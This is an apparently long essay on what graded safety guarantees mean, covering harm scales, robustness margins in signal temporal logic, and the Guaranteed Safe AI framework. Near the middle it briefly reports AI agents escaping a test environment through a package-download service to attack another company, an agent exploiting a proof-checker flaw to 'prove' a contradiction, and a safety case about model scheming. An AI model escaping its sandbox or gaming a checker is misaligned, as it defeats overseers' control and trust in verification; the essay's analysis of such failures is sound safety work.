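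This change brings the distances back, but it also ignores any quantiles that get worse. If the costs in the lower half of the distribution fell by 20 and those in the upper half rose by 50, the new condition would hold, even though the most harmful answers had become much more harmful. The researchers state that their guarantee of lower risk depends on no quantile getting worse, and that any such deterioration typically approaches zero by the end of training.

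Dominance also relies on comparisons between prompts, which people never judged. In the earlier example, the new model's costs of 0 and 3 are lower at both ranks than the old model's 1 and 4. If we add 10 to both models' costs for prompt 2, the new model's costs become 0 and 13 and the old model's become 4 and 11, so neither model dominates. Dominance therefore depends less than an average does on the distances between costs, but more on comparisons between prompts.

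According to the learned costs, 97% of answers were safe when training concentrated on the worst cases and 88% when it concentrated on a single quantile, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. For this comparison, the researchers set Safe RLHF's threshold at −10 because the original model's average cost was about 0. This threshold is sounder than 0 because it requires an improvement of about 10 over a known model.

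### Degrees defined by gambles

Expected harm has a good defence that doesn't rely on judged steps. The designers can define harm degrees by choices between gambles, so that averaging is part of what the numbers mean. They assign degree 0 to the absence of harm and degree 1 to a death. Then they ask the engineer what probability of a death, with no harm otherwise, would be exactly as bad as a broken wrist that is certain to happen. If the answer is one in 1,000, the broken wrist has degree 0.001.

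John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this works if a person's choices meet certain conditions. The person must rank all gambles consistently, and no outcome may be so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs a lesser harm. The most disputed condition, independence, requires that if one gamble is worse than another, it remains worse when we mix both with the same chance of a third outcome. Under these conditions, the worse gamble always has the higher expected degree, and the degrees form an interval scale. "Expected harm at most 0.2" then means that the robot's behaviour is no worse than a one-in-five chance of killing somebody.

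Put this way, 0.2 is a terrible guarantee. The designers can't have found their numbers by this method, because nobody would consider a bruised foot as bad as a one-in-five chance of death. An engineer might equate the bruise with a one-in-a-million chance of death, which would give it a degree of 0.000001. Useful bounds on this scale would have to be tiny. A bound of 0.000001 would allow the robot either to bruise a foot in every run or to kill somebody in one run in a million.

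The same engineer could still judge the step from no harm to a bruised foot to be a fifth as large as the step from no harm to a death. Each set of answers would yield an interval scale, and the two scales would put the outcomes in the same order but space them very differently. Comparing average harm on the scale from judged steps is therefore meaningful, but the engineer might not choose the robot with the lower average. For decisions under risk, it is better to average the degrees from gambles.

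Some people will reject independence. For example, somebody might accept a bruised foot to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, but not to reduce a two-in-a-million risk to one in a million. The two reductions are the same size, so expected harm treats them as practically equal, but many people care more about removing a risk completely. How harm is spread over people may also be a problem. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) argues that adding up each person's expected harm can give inappropriate answers, and looks to decision theory for alternatives.

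The defence doesn't apply to the language-model guarantees anyway, because the learned costs and toxicity scores came from raters who compared two answers or judged one, not from choices between gambles. Researchers who want to limit expected toxicity could instead ask raters whether a mildly insulting answer is worse than a one-in-1,000 chance of a violent threat.

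## Safety margins measured as physical distances

Engineers who test cars, aircraft and robots often use another kind of graded guarantee, measured in distances, speeds or temperatures instead of degrees of harm. Suppose the robot's designers require it to stay at least 2 metres from people, and prove that in their model it always does so with at least 0.5 metres to spare. They can calculate this margin without judging how harmful anything is. Because the margin is a length, the only admissible way to renumber it is to change the unit, and a competitor's margin of 1 metre would still be twice as large if both were measured in feet.

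Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, explain why a yes-or-no check is too crude for such systems. The check treats a quantity slightly over its limit the same as one far over it. But sensors are noisy and models are approximate, so a small change could bring the first quantity back under the limit.

### Robustness values

The designers can write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004. It describes quantities that vary over time, such as the distance to the nearest person, and can include time limits, such as "at some time in the next 60 seconds". The robustness value of a requirement is a signed number for how far a behaviour is from breaking it. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the standard rules for simple requirements:

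- "x is at least c" has the value x − c, and "x is at most c" has the value c − x.
- "Not A" has the value of A with the opposite sign.
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" has the larger.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) extends the rules to statements about a period of time. The value of "always A" is the smallest value that A takes during the period, and the value of "eventually A" is the largest.

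If the robot passes three people at distances of 3.1, 2.5 and 2.9 metres, the 2-metre rule has the values 1.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and "always at least 2 metres away" has the value 0.5. Suppose the robot must also come within 1 metre of its charger at some time during the hour, and its closest approach is 0.2 metres. That requirement has the value 0.8, so the two requirements together have the value 0.5. If the robot had passed somebody at 1.7 metres, the combined value would have been −0.3.

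Gödel logic has the same rules for "and" and "or", but its degrees represent an order, while these values are differences between lengths. Zero here marks the edge of what the specification allows, not the absence of harm.

### Soundness and nearby behaviours

A soundness theorem connects robustness values with ordinary truth by guaranteeing that a behaviour satisfies the requirement if its value is positive and violates it if its value is negative. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, point out that a value of zero does not determine whether the requirement is satisfied, because the behaviour is then on the boundary and the value does not record whether the boundary itself is allowed. Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, search for inputs that make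 a system fail, and they count zero as a failure because the slightest disturbance would cause one.

Soundness depends only on the sign, so it doesn't guarantee that the size of the value means anything. The designers could write the 2-metre rule as "the square of the distance is at least 4". Exactly the same behaviours satisfy it, but at 2.5 metres the value is now 6.25 − 4 = 2.25. Someone who read this as 2.25 metres would think the robot could stray more than 2 metres from its path and still obey the rule.

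Fainekos and Pappas avoid the problem by defining the value of a simple requirement as a distance. If the current state meets the requirement, the value is the distance to the nearest state that doesn't. If the current state breaks the requirement, the value is minus the distance to the nearest state that meets it. They define the distance between two behaviours as the largest distance between their states at any moment. They then prove a stronger theorem. If a behaviour has a nonzero value r, every behaviour closer to it than the size of r gets the same verdict.

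Suppose a person stands still and the robot's planned path never comes closer to them than 2.5 metres. If the real robot is always less than 0.5 metres from its planned position, it stays more than 2 metres from the person. The designers proved the margin for every run of the model, so the guarantee covers any real robot whose position always stays within 0.5 metres of its position in some run. A bound on the harm degree does not by itself protect against model error. For example, a run in which a wheel misses someone's toe by 1 centimetre has a harm degree of 0, but if the model is off by 2 centimetres, the real wheel could bruise the person's foot.

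If the person also moves unexpectedly, the margin has to cover both errors. If the robot and the person are each 0.3 metres closer to the other than the model predicts, they end up 1.9 metres apart. Donzé and Maler state the theorem for the quantities in the requirement. Here that quantity is the distance between robot and person, which may change by less than 0.5 metres. The designers can then work out that the robot and the person may each be out of place by less than 0.25 metres.

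The computed value can be smaller than the true distance from a violation but never larger, so it never makes a behaviour look safer than it is. In an example adapted from Fainekos and Pappas, a robot in a corridor must always be in zone A, which runs from −1 to 2 metres, or in zone B, which runs from −2 to 1 metres. At 0, it would have to move 2 metres to leave both zones, but it is only 1 metre from the nearer edge of each, so "A or B" gets the value 1. The value is exact when a behaviour satisfies a requirement built from simple conditions using only "and" and "always".

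In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) use margins to control machines that affect one another, such as a network of tanks. The requirements set limits on weighted sums of quantities. If the real behaviour deviates from the plan by a bounded amount, the margin shrinks by at most the largest change this can cause in any of the sums. A planner can subtract that change from the margin in advance and check that the result is not negative.

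A margin in metres gives limited protection against delays. A robot that travels at 1 metre per second and runs a second late is 1 metre from its planned position, which is twice the 0.5-metre margin. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how much earlier or later events could happen without changing the verdict. It is measured in seconds, so it too has a physical unit.

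### Metres and battery charge

Robustness values stop being distances when a requirement combines different kinds of quantity. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) describes a robot whose position, between 0 and 10, must be above 5 and whose battery charge, between 0 and 100, must be above 30. At position 6 with a charge of 80, the margins are 1 and 50, and the robustness of the combined requirement is the smaller margin, 1. It would still be 1 if the charge were 31. If the position is in metres and we convert it to centimetres, the margins become 100 and 50, so the robustness becomes 50, which is the battery's margin.

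Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) discuss this limitation in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, which is about software that checks systems while they run. When a requirement combines signals with different physical units, its value has no direct physical interpretation, because taking the larger of two values compares incompatible quantities. They note that their method inherits this problem from the standard definition of such values in signal temporal logic (STL).

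The theorem about nearby behaviours holds in either unit, but it covers different behaviours. In metres, the value of 1 allows the position to change by less than 1 metre and the charge by less than 1 point. In centimetres, the value of 50 allows changes of less than half a metre and less than 50 points. The designers could avoid choosing a unit by publishing both margins, 1 metre and 50 points. The robot meets both requirements as long as each quantity changes by less than its own margin.

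But algorithms that search for failures usually need a single number. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls the resulting difficulty the "scale problem". In its example, at every moment either a car's engine must run below 4,000 revolutions per minute or the car must be going faster than 20. At 3,000 revolutions and a speed of 10, the margins are 1,000 and −10. The search uses only the larger margin, which doesn't change when the car's speed changes slightly.

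Chalupa and colleagues suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range. Mehdipour and colleagues consider such normalization essential in practice, and in effect they divide each margin by the width of the range. At position 6 with a charge of 35, the robot's margins become 1/10 = 0.1 and 5/100 = 0.05, so the battery seems closer to failing. But if the same robot works in a building 100 metres long, the position margin becomes 0.01, and the position seems closer to failing even though the robot's place and charge are the same. By choosing the ranges, the designers decide how many points of charge are equivalent to a metre, much as they have to match levels of injury with levels of privacy loss before comparing them.

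Peltomäki and Porres show how much the choice of range can change a scaled margin. They require a car to stay below a speed of 50 for the first 10 seconds, or its engine to exceed 2,700 revolutions per minute at some time in the first 30. The car's speed peaks at 5, which leaves a margin of 45. Dividing by 2,100, the largest margin either condition could have, gives about 0.02, which makes the car look close to failing. Dividing by 50, the largest margin the speed condition could have, gives 0.9. They reasonably prefer 0.9, but they acknowledge that scaled values compare closeness to failure only proportionally. One behaviour can have a lower scaled value than another and still be further from failing in absolute terms.

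*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) instead applies the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes all values between −1 and 1 and keeps their signs. This makes machine learning less sensitive to extreme values, but it removes the physical meaning. A margin of half a metre becomes 0.46 if we enter it in metres, and almost exactly 1 if we enter it in centimetres.

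A physical distance may also be the wrong thing to measure. A car 5 metres from an obstacle is in more danger at high speed than when parked. Lin, Li and Althoff (2023), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, object that engineers usually define the values of simple requirements without considering how the vehicle can move. They simulate many possible futures and estimate how likely a traffic rule is to stay obeyed, or stay broken, over the next few moments. This probability is more informative about danger than a distance, but they then rescale it using the highest and lowest possible probabilities, which they may estimate from a dataset. A score of 1 can therefore mean "as secure as the most secure case in this dataset", and the same situation could score differently with another dataset. The unscaled probability would not have this problem.

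### Averaged margins

The usual robustness value depends only on the worst moment and the worst requirement. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta call these effects "locality" and "masking" in a second paper, *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019). They are a nuisance for planning algorithms, which get no credit for improving anything else. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) had already introduced averaged versions of the temporal operators, and Mehdipour and colleagues extended averaging to "and" and "or". If all the normalized margins η₁, …, ηₙ are positive, their score for "always" is

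((1 + η₁)(1 + η₂) … (1 + ηₙ))^(1/n) − 1

If any margin is zero or negative, the score is instead the average of all the margins, with the positive ones counted as 0. A positive score therefore still means that the behaviour satisfies the requirement.

In one test, they planned routes for a robot that had to visit two regions in turn, and randomly disturbed its controls. Routes planned with the averaged score failed 41% of the time, compared with 58% for routes planned with a smoothed version of the usual value. The averaged score was higher for routes that stayed longer in each region, so a disturbance at one moment was less likely to make the route fail.

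A disturbance smaller than the score can still break the requirement, so the score is not a safe distance. One of Mehdipour and colleagues' example signals has a smallest margin of 0.1 and an averaged score of 0.41, which is what the formula gives for margins of 0.5 at four moments and 0.1 at a fifth. A disturbance of 0.2 at the fifth moment would break the requirement. This contradicts their claim that a disturbance up to the size of the score cannot change the verdict.

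Averaging also makes the ranking of plans depend on the range of distances the designers assume, even if every margin is in metres. Suppose plan A always has a margin of 4 metres, while plan B has 1 metre at one moment and 7.6 metres at another. If the designers assume a range of up to 10 metres, A scores 0.400 and B 0.391. If they assume 100 metres, A scores 0.040 and B 0.042, so B ranks higher. Ranking the plans by their smallest margin puts A first whatever the range.

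### From harm degrees to metres

The designers can derive a distance from a harm degree if they know how quickly the degree changes with position. Suppose they chose the 2-metre rule because the robot carries a bottle that gives off dangerous fumes. Right beside the bottle, the harm degree is 1, the same as for a death. It falls steadily with distance, to 0.2 (the same as for a bruised foot) at 2 metres and 0 at 2.5 metres. Keeping the harm degree below 0.2 then means staying more than 2 metres away.

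Let L be the most that the harm degree can change per metre, and suppose the designers prove that the degree always stays at least d below the threshold. The degree would have to rise by at least d to reach the threshold, and it rises by at most L per metre, so the boundary is at least d/L metres away. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves a similar limit, that the robustness values of two behaviours differ by at most a constant times the largest deviation between them. The constant depends on the formula and on how quickly the quantities in it can change.

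For the fumes, L is 0.4 per metre. If the robot stays at least 2.5 metres from everyone, the degree is always 0, so d is 0.2 and d/L is 0.5 metres. This is the true margin, but the calculation gives it only for some numberings:

| Numbering | Threshold | Gap d | Largest change per metre, L | d/L | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Squares | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.05 m | 0.5 m |
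| Square roots | 0.447 | 0.447 | no finite limit | none | 0.5 m |

The squared degrees change fastest beside the bottle, which makes L large. If the designers considered only distances between 2 and 2.5 metres, L would be 0.16 and d/L would be 0.25 metres, still half the true distance. With square roots, the degree rises infinitely steeply as somebody comes within 2.5 metres, so the method gives no distance. All these bounds are true, but they differ because squaring and taking roots change d and L in different proportions. Replacing each degree x with ax + b multiplies both d and L by a, so d/L stays the same if the degrees form an interval scale.

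The true distance depends only on the order of the harms. The level set, which here contains every position more harmless than a bruised foot, is the same under all three numberings, and so is the robot's distance from its boundary. Designers should therefore measure that distance directly if they can. The bound d/L is useful when the boundary is too complicated to locate but designers can still find an upper limit on how fast the degree changes.

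The bound fails for the robot's original outcomes in every numbering. The harm degree jumps from 0 to 0.2 when a wheel first presses on a foot, so no finite L exists. The distance between the wheel and the nearest foot is still well defined, and the designers can prove a margin for it.

A distance from one boundary doesn't show how harmful it would be to go far beyond it. The designers can show this by measuring distances from several reference cases. The fumes are as harmful as a bruised foot at 2 metres and as a broken wrist (0.6) at 1 metre, so a robot that stays 2.5 metres from everyone has a margin of 0.5 metres before the first level of harm and 1.5 metres before the second.

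## What a person relying on a graded theorem can conclude

The designers' theorem is about a model, but the building manager, a regulator who licenses the robot and an employee who walks past it have to make decisions about a real robot in a real building. All three need premises that the proof does not supply.

### From the proof to a decision

On an ordinal scale, the theorem means that every outcome the robot can reach in the model has a lower harm degree than a bruised foot. The manager wants to conclude that nothing the robot does in the building will be as harmful as a bruised foot. This follows if three more things are true:

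- The model fits the world, so that whatever the real robot can do, the robot in the model can do too.
- The membership function matches the manager's own ordering of harms, at least to the extent that the manager considers everything it places below a bruised foot less harmful than one.
- Both of these still hold in the places and at the times where the robot will work.

The manager can check the model against one building. The regulator needs a model that fits every building where the company may sell the robot, and an ordering of harms that the public can accept. The employee has to accept an ordering of harms that someone else chose, and usually can't inspect the model. Even if all the premises hold, the manager still has to judge whether the deliveries are worth having the walls scraped regularly.

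*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an AI safety conference, distinguishes verification (did we build the system right?) from validation (did we build the right system?). A proof is a form of verification, and according to the statement, it gives a 100% guarantee only under specified assumptions.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) lists four conditions that a safety proof depends on but does not establish. The program that checks the proof must accept only real proofs, and the mathematical theory behind the proof must be consistent. The definitions must express what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed system. A manager can usually leave the checker and the theory to mathematicians, though checkers have faults. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker,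 fixed several flaws that AI had helped to find. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to "prove" a contradiction in two ways.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. They escaped through a service that the testers had treated as a channel for downloading software packages. The testers' model did not match the real system, because the agents could also use the service to send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the testers' model would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

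### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that makes these premises explicit. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model. Formally, the specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates this number, which must lie in some permissible set.

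A harm degree can enter through that number, but so can other things:

| What the number is | A permissible set for the robot | What it requires of harm degrees |
|---|---|---|
| The highest harm degree the robot can reach | everything below a bruised foot's degree | an order |
| The probability of an outcome at least as harmful as a bruised foot | at most 0.001 | an order |
| The expected harm degree | at most 0.2 | an interval scale |

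The framework allows all three, so a manager who learns only that "the value is below 0.2" has to ask what the value is.

Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch a definition of harm. Every outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and a "default utility" represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a bruised foot has a utility of 0.8, an undisturbed walk has a utility of 1, and the robot could have stopped in time. The robot has caused harm if the default is 1, but not if it is 0.75, which a designer might choose because people in a busy corridor get bumped anyway.

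This definition only compares utilities, so renumbering them with any increasing function leaves its verdicts unchanged, provided the default is renumbered the same way. The default is the reference case, and nobody can interpret "no harm" without knowing what it is. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and describe "harm" as a vague predicate with controversial edge cases. They rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in all contexts. The robot's theorem is at level 3, which is for handwritten specifications of limited properties.

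### Does the model cover the building?

Nobody can model a building full of people exactly, but Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, argues in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can put a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees. The robot's model could let people step in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. It would cover everyone who stays within that speed without predicting their movements. If every real run is among the model's runs, the theorem also holds for the real robot. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation.

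One critic replying to Ammann called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible", and another asked how anyone would produce one for human psychology. Ammann's position is convincing when the harm is a wheel running over a foot, because people have a top speed. The critics have a better case when the robot reads a medical label aloud, because the harm depends on who hears it and what they do next. A model that allowed for every reaction would include some that lead to a colleague losing a job, so the designers could prove the bound only by preventing the robot from speaking.

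Small chances of error in the model also add up over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A guarantee over n steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 100,000 and the robot takes one step per second, this lower bound is about 75% for an eight-hour day.

Comparing the model with the robot's own records may not reveal the error. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI agent that learns from the results of its own actions can, if its model of the world is flawed, behave in ways that produce evidence for the flaw. The robot's designers could be misled in a similar way. If the robot avoids the lobby at lunchtime, its records will fit a model that is completely wrong about lunchtime crowds.

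Premises that held at first can become false in a new context. Song and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, and the robot may likewise fail when the company installs a second one. The ordering of harms can change too. A blocked corridor is a nuisance in an office, but in a hospital it may be far worse than a bruised foot.

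People can also apply thresholds in contexts they were not made for. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating AI Group Fairness*, describe a common rule that allows a relative difference of 20% between groups. The rule comes from guidelines on how often men and women receive a favourable decision. Researchers also apply it to differences in error rates, and Krasanakis and Papadopoulos find no justification for doing so.

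Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a deployed system for signs that its model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup system that can take over. Monitoring is useful because the guarantee is conditional, although the critic who found overapproximations laughable objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. A monitor can check some of the conditions, such as how fast people are moving, but not whether they still rank harms in the same way. The designers have to ask them again to find that out.

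### Young's impossibility argument

All of this assumes that someone can write down which outcomes are harmful. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can do so completely. Let O be the true classification of outcomes as harmful or not, and let I be the information in a specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about an outcome's true classification before consulting the specification. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of this uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that if the truth about harm is external to the specification, then

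I(O;I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains. The paper gives only a sketch of a proof. Because O is external, it contains information that the specification lacks, whereas a complete specification would have to determine O fully.

The sketch does not establish the theorem, because a specification can completely copy information that originates elsewhere. Suppose the robot's five outcomes are equally likely, and the manager considers a bruised foot, a broken wrist and a death harmful and the other two harmless. Then H(O) is about 0.97 bits. A five-row table of the manager's verdicts removes all 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the two sides of the inequality are equal, which the theorem's < rules out. Elsewhere Young writes the inequality with ≤. That version is a standard fact of information theory, and it permits a complete specification.

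Young also proposes I(O;I)/H(O) as a "safety-capability ratio", with higher values for better aligned systems. In the same example, it rewards the wrong specifications:

| The specification forbids | Ratio | Harm it allows |
|---|---|---|
| scraped wall, bruised foot, broken wrist, death | 0.33 | none |
| broken wrist, death | 0.43 | bruised foot |
| no harm, scraped wall | 1 | bruised foot, broken wrist, death |

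The last specification gets a perfect score because it is always wrong, so reversing its verdicts would give the truth. A safety guarantee instead requires that the specification never allow a really harmful outcome. An overcautious specification can meet that requirement while leaving a lot of uncertainty about O.

The argument also assumes that harm is a yes-or-no matter with one correct answer for each outcome. Young acknowledges that degrees of harm and competing value systems would enrich the framework. But one of Young's examples, a choice between treating five moderately injured patients and one severely injured patient, is hard because people disagree about which choice does less harm. If there is no fact about which does less harm, a specification can't be incomplete for leaving that fact out.

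Young's case is more persuasive on new kinds of harm. A robot may follow every rule and still cause psychological harm, which its designers never listed. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes this weakness to specifications that are closed to revision, and explicitly does not claim that specifying is useless. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that written principles and preference data only move the problem into the specification, but grants that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. A parcel robot in one building comes close to such a narrow problem, unlike a chatbot that answers any question.

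The robot's designers can forbid every outcome that nobody has classified. If the list of classified outcomes is incomplete, the robot then misses deliveries instead of causing harm. This works only for harms that the model can represent. If the model's states don't record who is listening, no rule in the model can forbid reading a label to the wrong person.

### Errors in the membership function

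Designers may say that their membership function is "correct to within 0.05". If that is true, a proof that the function assigns a degree of harm below 0.2 guarantees that the correct degree is below 0.25. To guarantee that the correct degree is below 0.2, they would have to prove that the assigned degree is below 0.15.

This calculation works only if the distances between degrees are meaningful. Suppose the designers give an outcome 0.9 when the correct degree is 0.95. Squaring every degree changes these to 0.81 and about 0.90, so the error grows from 0.05 to about 0.09. On an interval scale, the designers can state the tolerance as a fraction of a known step. In the original numbers, 0.05 is a quarter of the step from no harm to a bruised foot, and it stays a quarter under every renumbering of the form ax + b.

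On an ordinal scale, the error that matters is putting a case on the wrong side of the reference case. If the designers give 0.19 to an outcome that belongs at 0.21, the theorem may fail to rule out something worse than a bruised foot. If they give a death 0.3 instead of 1, the theorem still rules it out. Putting a harmless outcome above the bruised foot restricts the robot more but doesn't make it more dangerous.

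Let B be the level set of outcomes that the designers place below a bruised foot, and let B* be the set that the manager would place there. The theorem guarantees that the robot will cause only outcomes in B. The manager can rely on it if every outcome in B that the robot can reach is also in B*.

The designers can look for exceptions by asking the manager about a random sample of outcomes from B. If a sample of 300 contains no exceptions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such outcomes are exceptions. But the robot doesn't choose its outcomes at random. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a system optimizes for it. Suppose the function treats pushing a trolley into somebody's path like scraping a wall. A planner looking for the fastest permitted route may then push trolleys into people's paths whenever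 that saves time.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos let stakeholders decide which errors matter. The stakeholders rate discrimination in example cases from 0 to 1. The researchers train a model to reproduce these ratings from measurable quantities, and the stakeholders then judge whether the remaining deviations are acceptable. In an invented example with five cases, the stakeholders accept a small deviation in one. The robot's designers could use the same procedure, but should show people the cases that changed sides instead of the size of the deviations.

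### A bound for every acceptable ordering

Sometimes there is no single correct function to approximate, because people rank harms differently or because, as Smith holds, many assignments of degrees are equally correct. The designers can then prove the bound for all of them. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the acceptable membership functions, the theorem becomes:

for every reachable state s and every acceptable function hᵢ, hᵢ(s) < hᵢ(bruised foot)

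Each acceptable function has its own set of outcomes with a lower degree of harm than a bruised foot, and the theorem guarantees that the robot's outcome is in all of these sets. The formula has to compare outcomes with a bruised foot rather than with 0.2, because if an acceptable function gives a bruised foot a degree of 0.15, "below 0.2" would allow bruised feet.

Suppose three people compare some outcomes with a bruised foot:

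| Outcome | Manager | Wheelchair user | Employee with a private diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped wall | less harmful | less harmful | less harmful |
| Spilled coffee | less harmful | less harmful | less harmful |
| Corridor blocked for ten minutes | less harmful | more harmful | less harmful |
| Medical label read aloud | less harmful | less harmful | more harmful |

The manager's ordering allows all four outcomes, and the other two allow three each. The intersection contains only the scraped wall and the spilled coffee. All three people can rely on the result, but the robot now has to keep quiet and stay out of narrow corridors.

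As the number of people rises, fewer outcomes are allowed. If ten people each rule out a different 5% of the outcomes that the manager would allow, half of those outcomes remain. One person who ranks a scraped wall as worse than a bruised foot, perhaps because the panelling is antique, rules out scraped walls for everyone. The proof method can further limit what the robot may do. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal system can certify every acceptable behaviour once behaviours become complex enough, so the robot may have to give up routes that are safe on every ordering. The paper suggests attaching a separate proof to each behaviour instead.

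A majority vote would rule out fewer outcomes. Song and colleagues consider disagreement about how AI should behave fundamentally unsolvable, but note that many institutions accept voting as a way to deal with it. Majority votes over many alternatives can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but that can't happen here because people compare each outcome only with a bruised foot. In the table, a majority allows all four outcomes, so the wheelchair user would have no guarantee against something they consider worse than a bruised foot. They should at least be able to learn this from the published theorem.

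### The robot's theorem rewritten

Real safety arguments often leave such information out. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the case did not concretely specify the threshold of severe harm for the setting where people would use the model. The headline claim was also broader than the argument, because it covered any severe harm from a misaligned model.

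The robot's designers could avoid both problems by replacing "harm degree stays below 0.2" with this:

> In version 3 of the model, the robot never causes an outcome that any of our twelve judges ranked as at least as harmful as the reference case, or could not rank against it.

They would publish the following details with it:

- **Reference case:** A wheel rolls over the toes of an adult in ordinary shoes. The toes hurt for a day and stay bruised for a week. Nothing breaks, and the person needs no treatment and misses no work.
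- **Judges:** Four safety engineers, six people who work in the building, among them two wheelchair users, and two visitors.
- **Scale and evidence:** Ordinal. Each judge ranked the model's 40 kinds of outcome twice, a month apart. If a judge put an outcome on different sides of the reference case, we used the stricter answer. We did not test distances.
- **Renumbering:** Anyone may replace a judge's degrees with others in the same order, provided the degree of the reference case changes with them.
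- **Conditions:** One robot, dry floors, the loudspeaker off, and nobody moving faster than 2 metres per second. A monitor stops the robot if it detects a breach.

The manager can now compare the conditions with the building. The employee can imagine the reference case and check whether anyone in a similar position was among the judges. A regulator can require every company to use the same reference case.

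Designers need more evidence to say how far an outcome lies from no harm. The judged steps between levels of harm would have to support an interval scale, and the designers would have to publish both ends of the scale and the tests.

### Reasons to keep the number

The number 0.2 no longer appears in the guarantee, but the designers may still want harm degrees when building the robot. A learning algorithm can use a numerical degree to tell which small change would make the robot better. It can't do this with "less harmful than the reference case", which is only true or false. But the spacing of the degrees affects what the robot does. Suppose a planner minimizes the delay in minutes plus ten times the harm degree, and can save half a minute by scraping a wall. If the scrape has degree 0.1, it adds 1 to the total, so the planner takes the longer route. If the degrees are squared, the scrape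 has degree 0.01 and adds only 0.1, so the planner scrapes the wall. The rewritten theorem holds for both robots if the designers enforce it separately from the planner's score.

Numbers are also useful for monitoring. If the highest degree in each day's records rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the manager has a warning before anyone bruises a foot. This warning depends only on the order of the degrees, whereas a rise in the daily average may only reflect how they are spaced. Either figure can also shift when the company upgrades the language model that rates the incidents.

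Comparing versions of the robot requires the most care. Suppose the company proves a bound of 0.18 for one version and 0.12 for the next, with the same membership function. The new guarantee is stricter if some kind of outcome has a degree from 0.12 up to 0.18, but on an ordinal scale nobody can call the robot a third safer. It may not be safer at all, because both bounds are upper limits. The worst outcome may be a scraped wall in both versions, and the designers may just have found a better proof.
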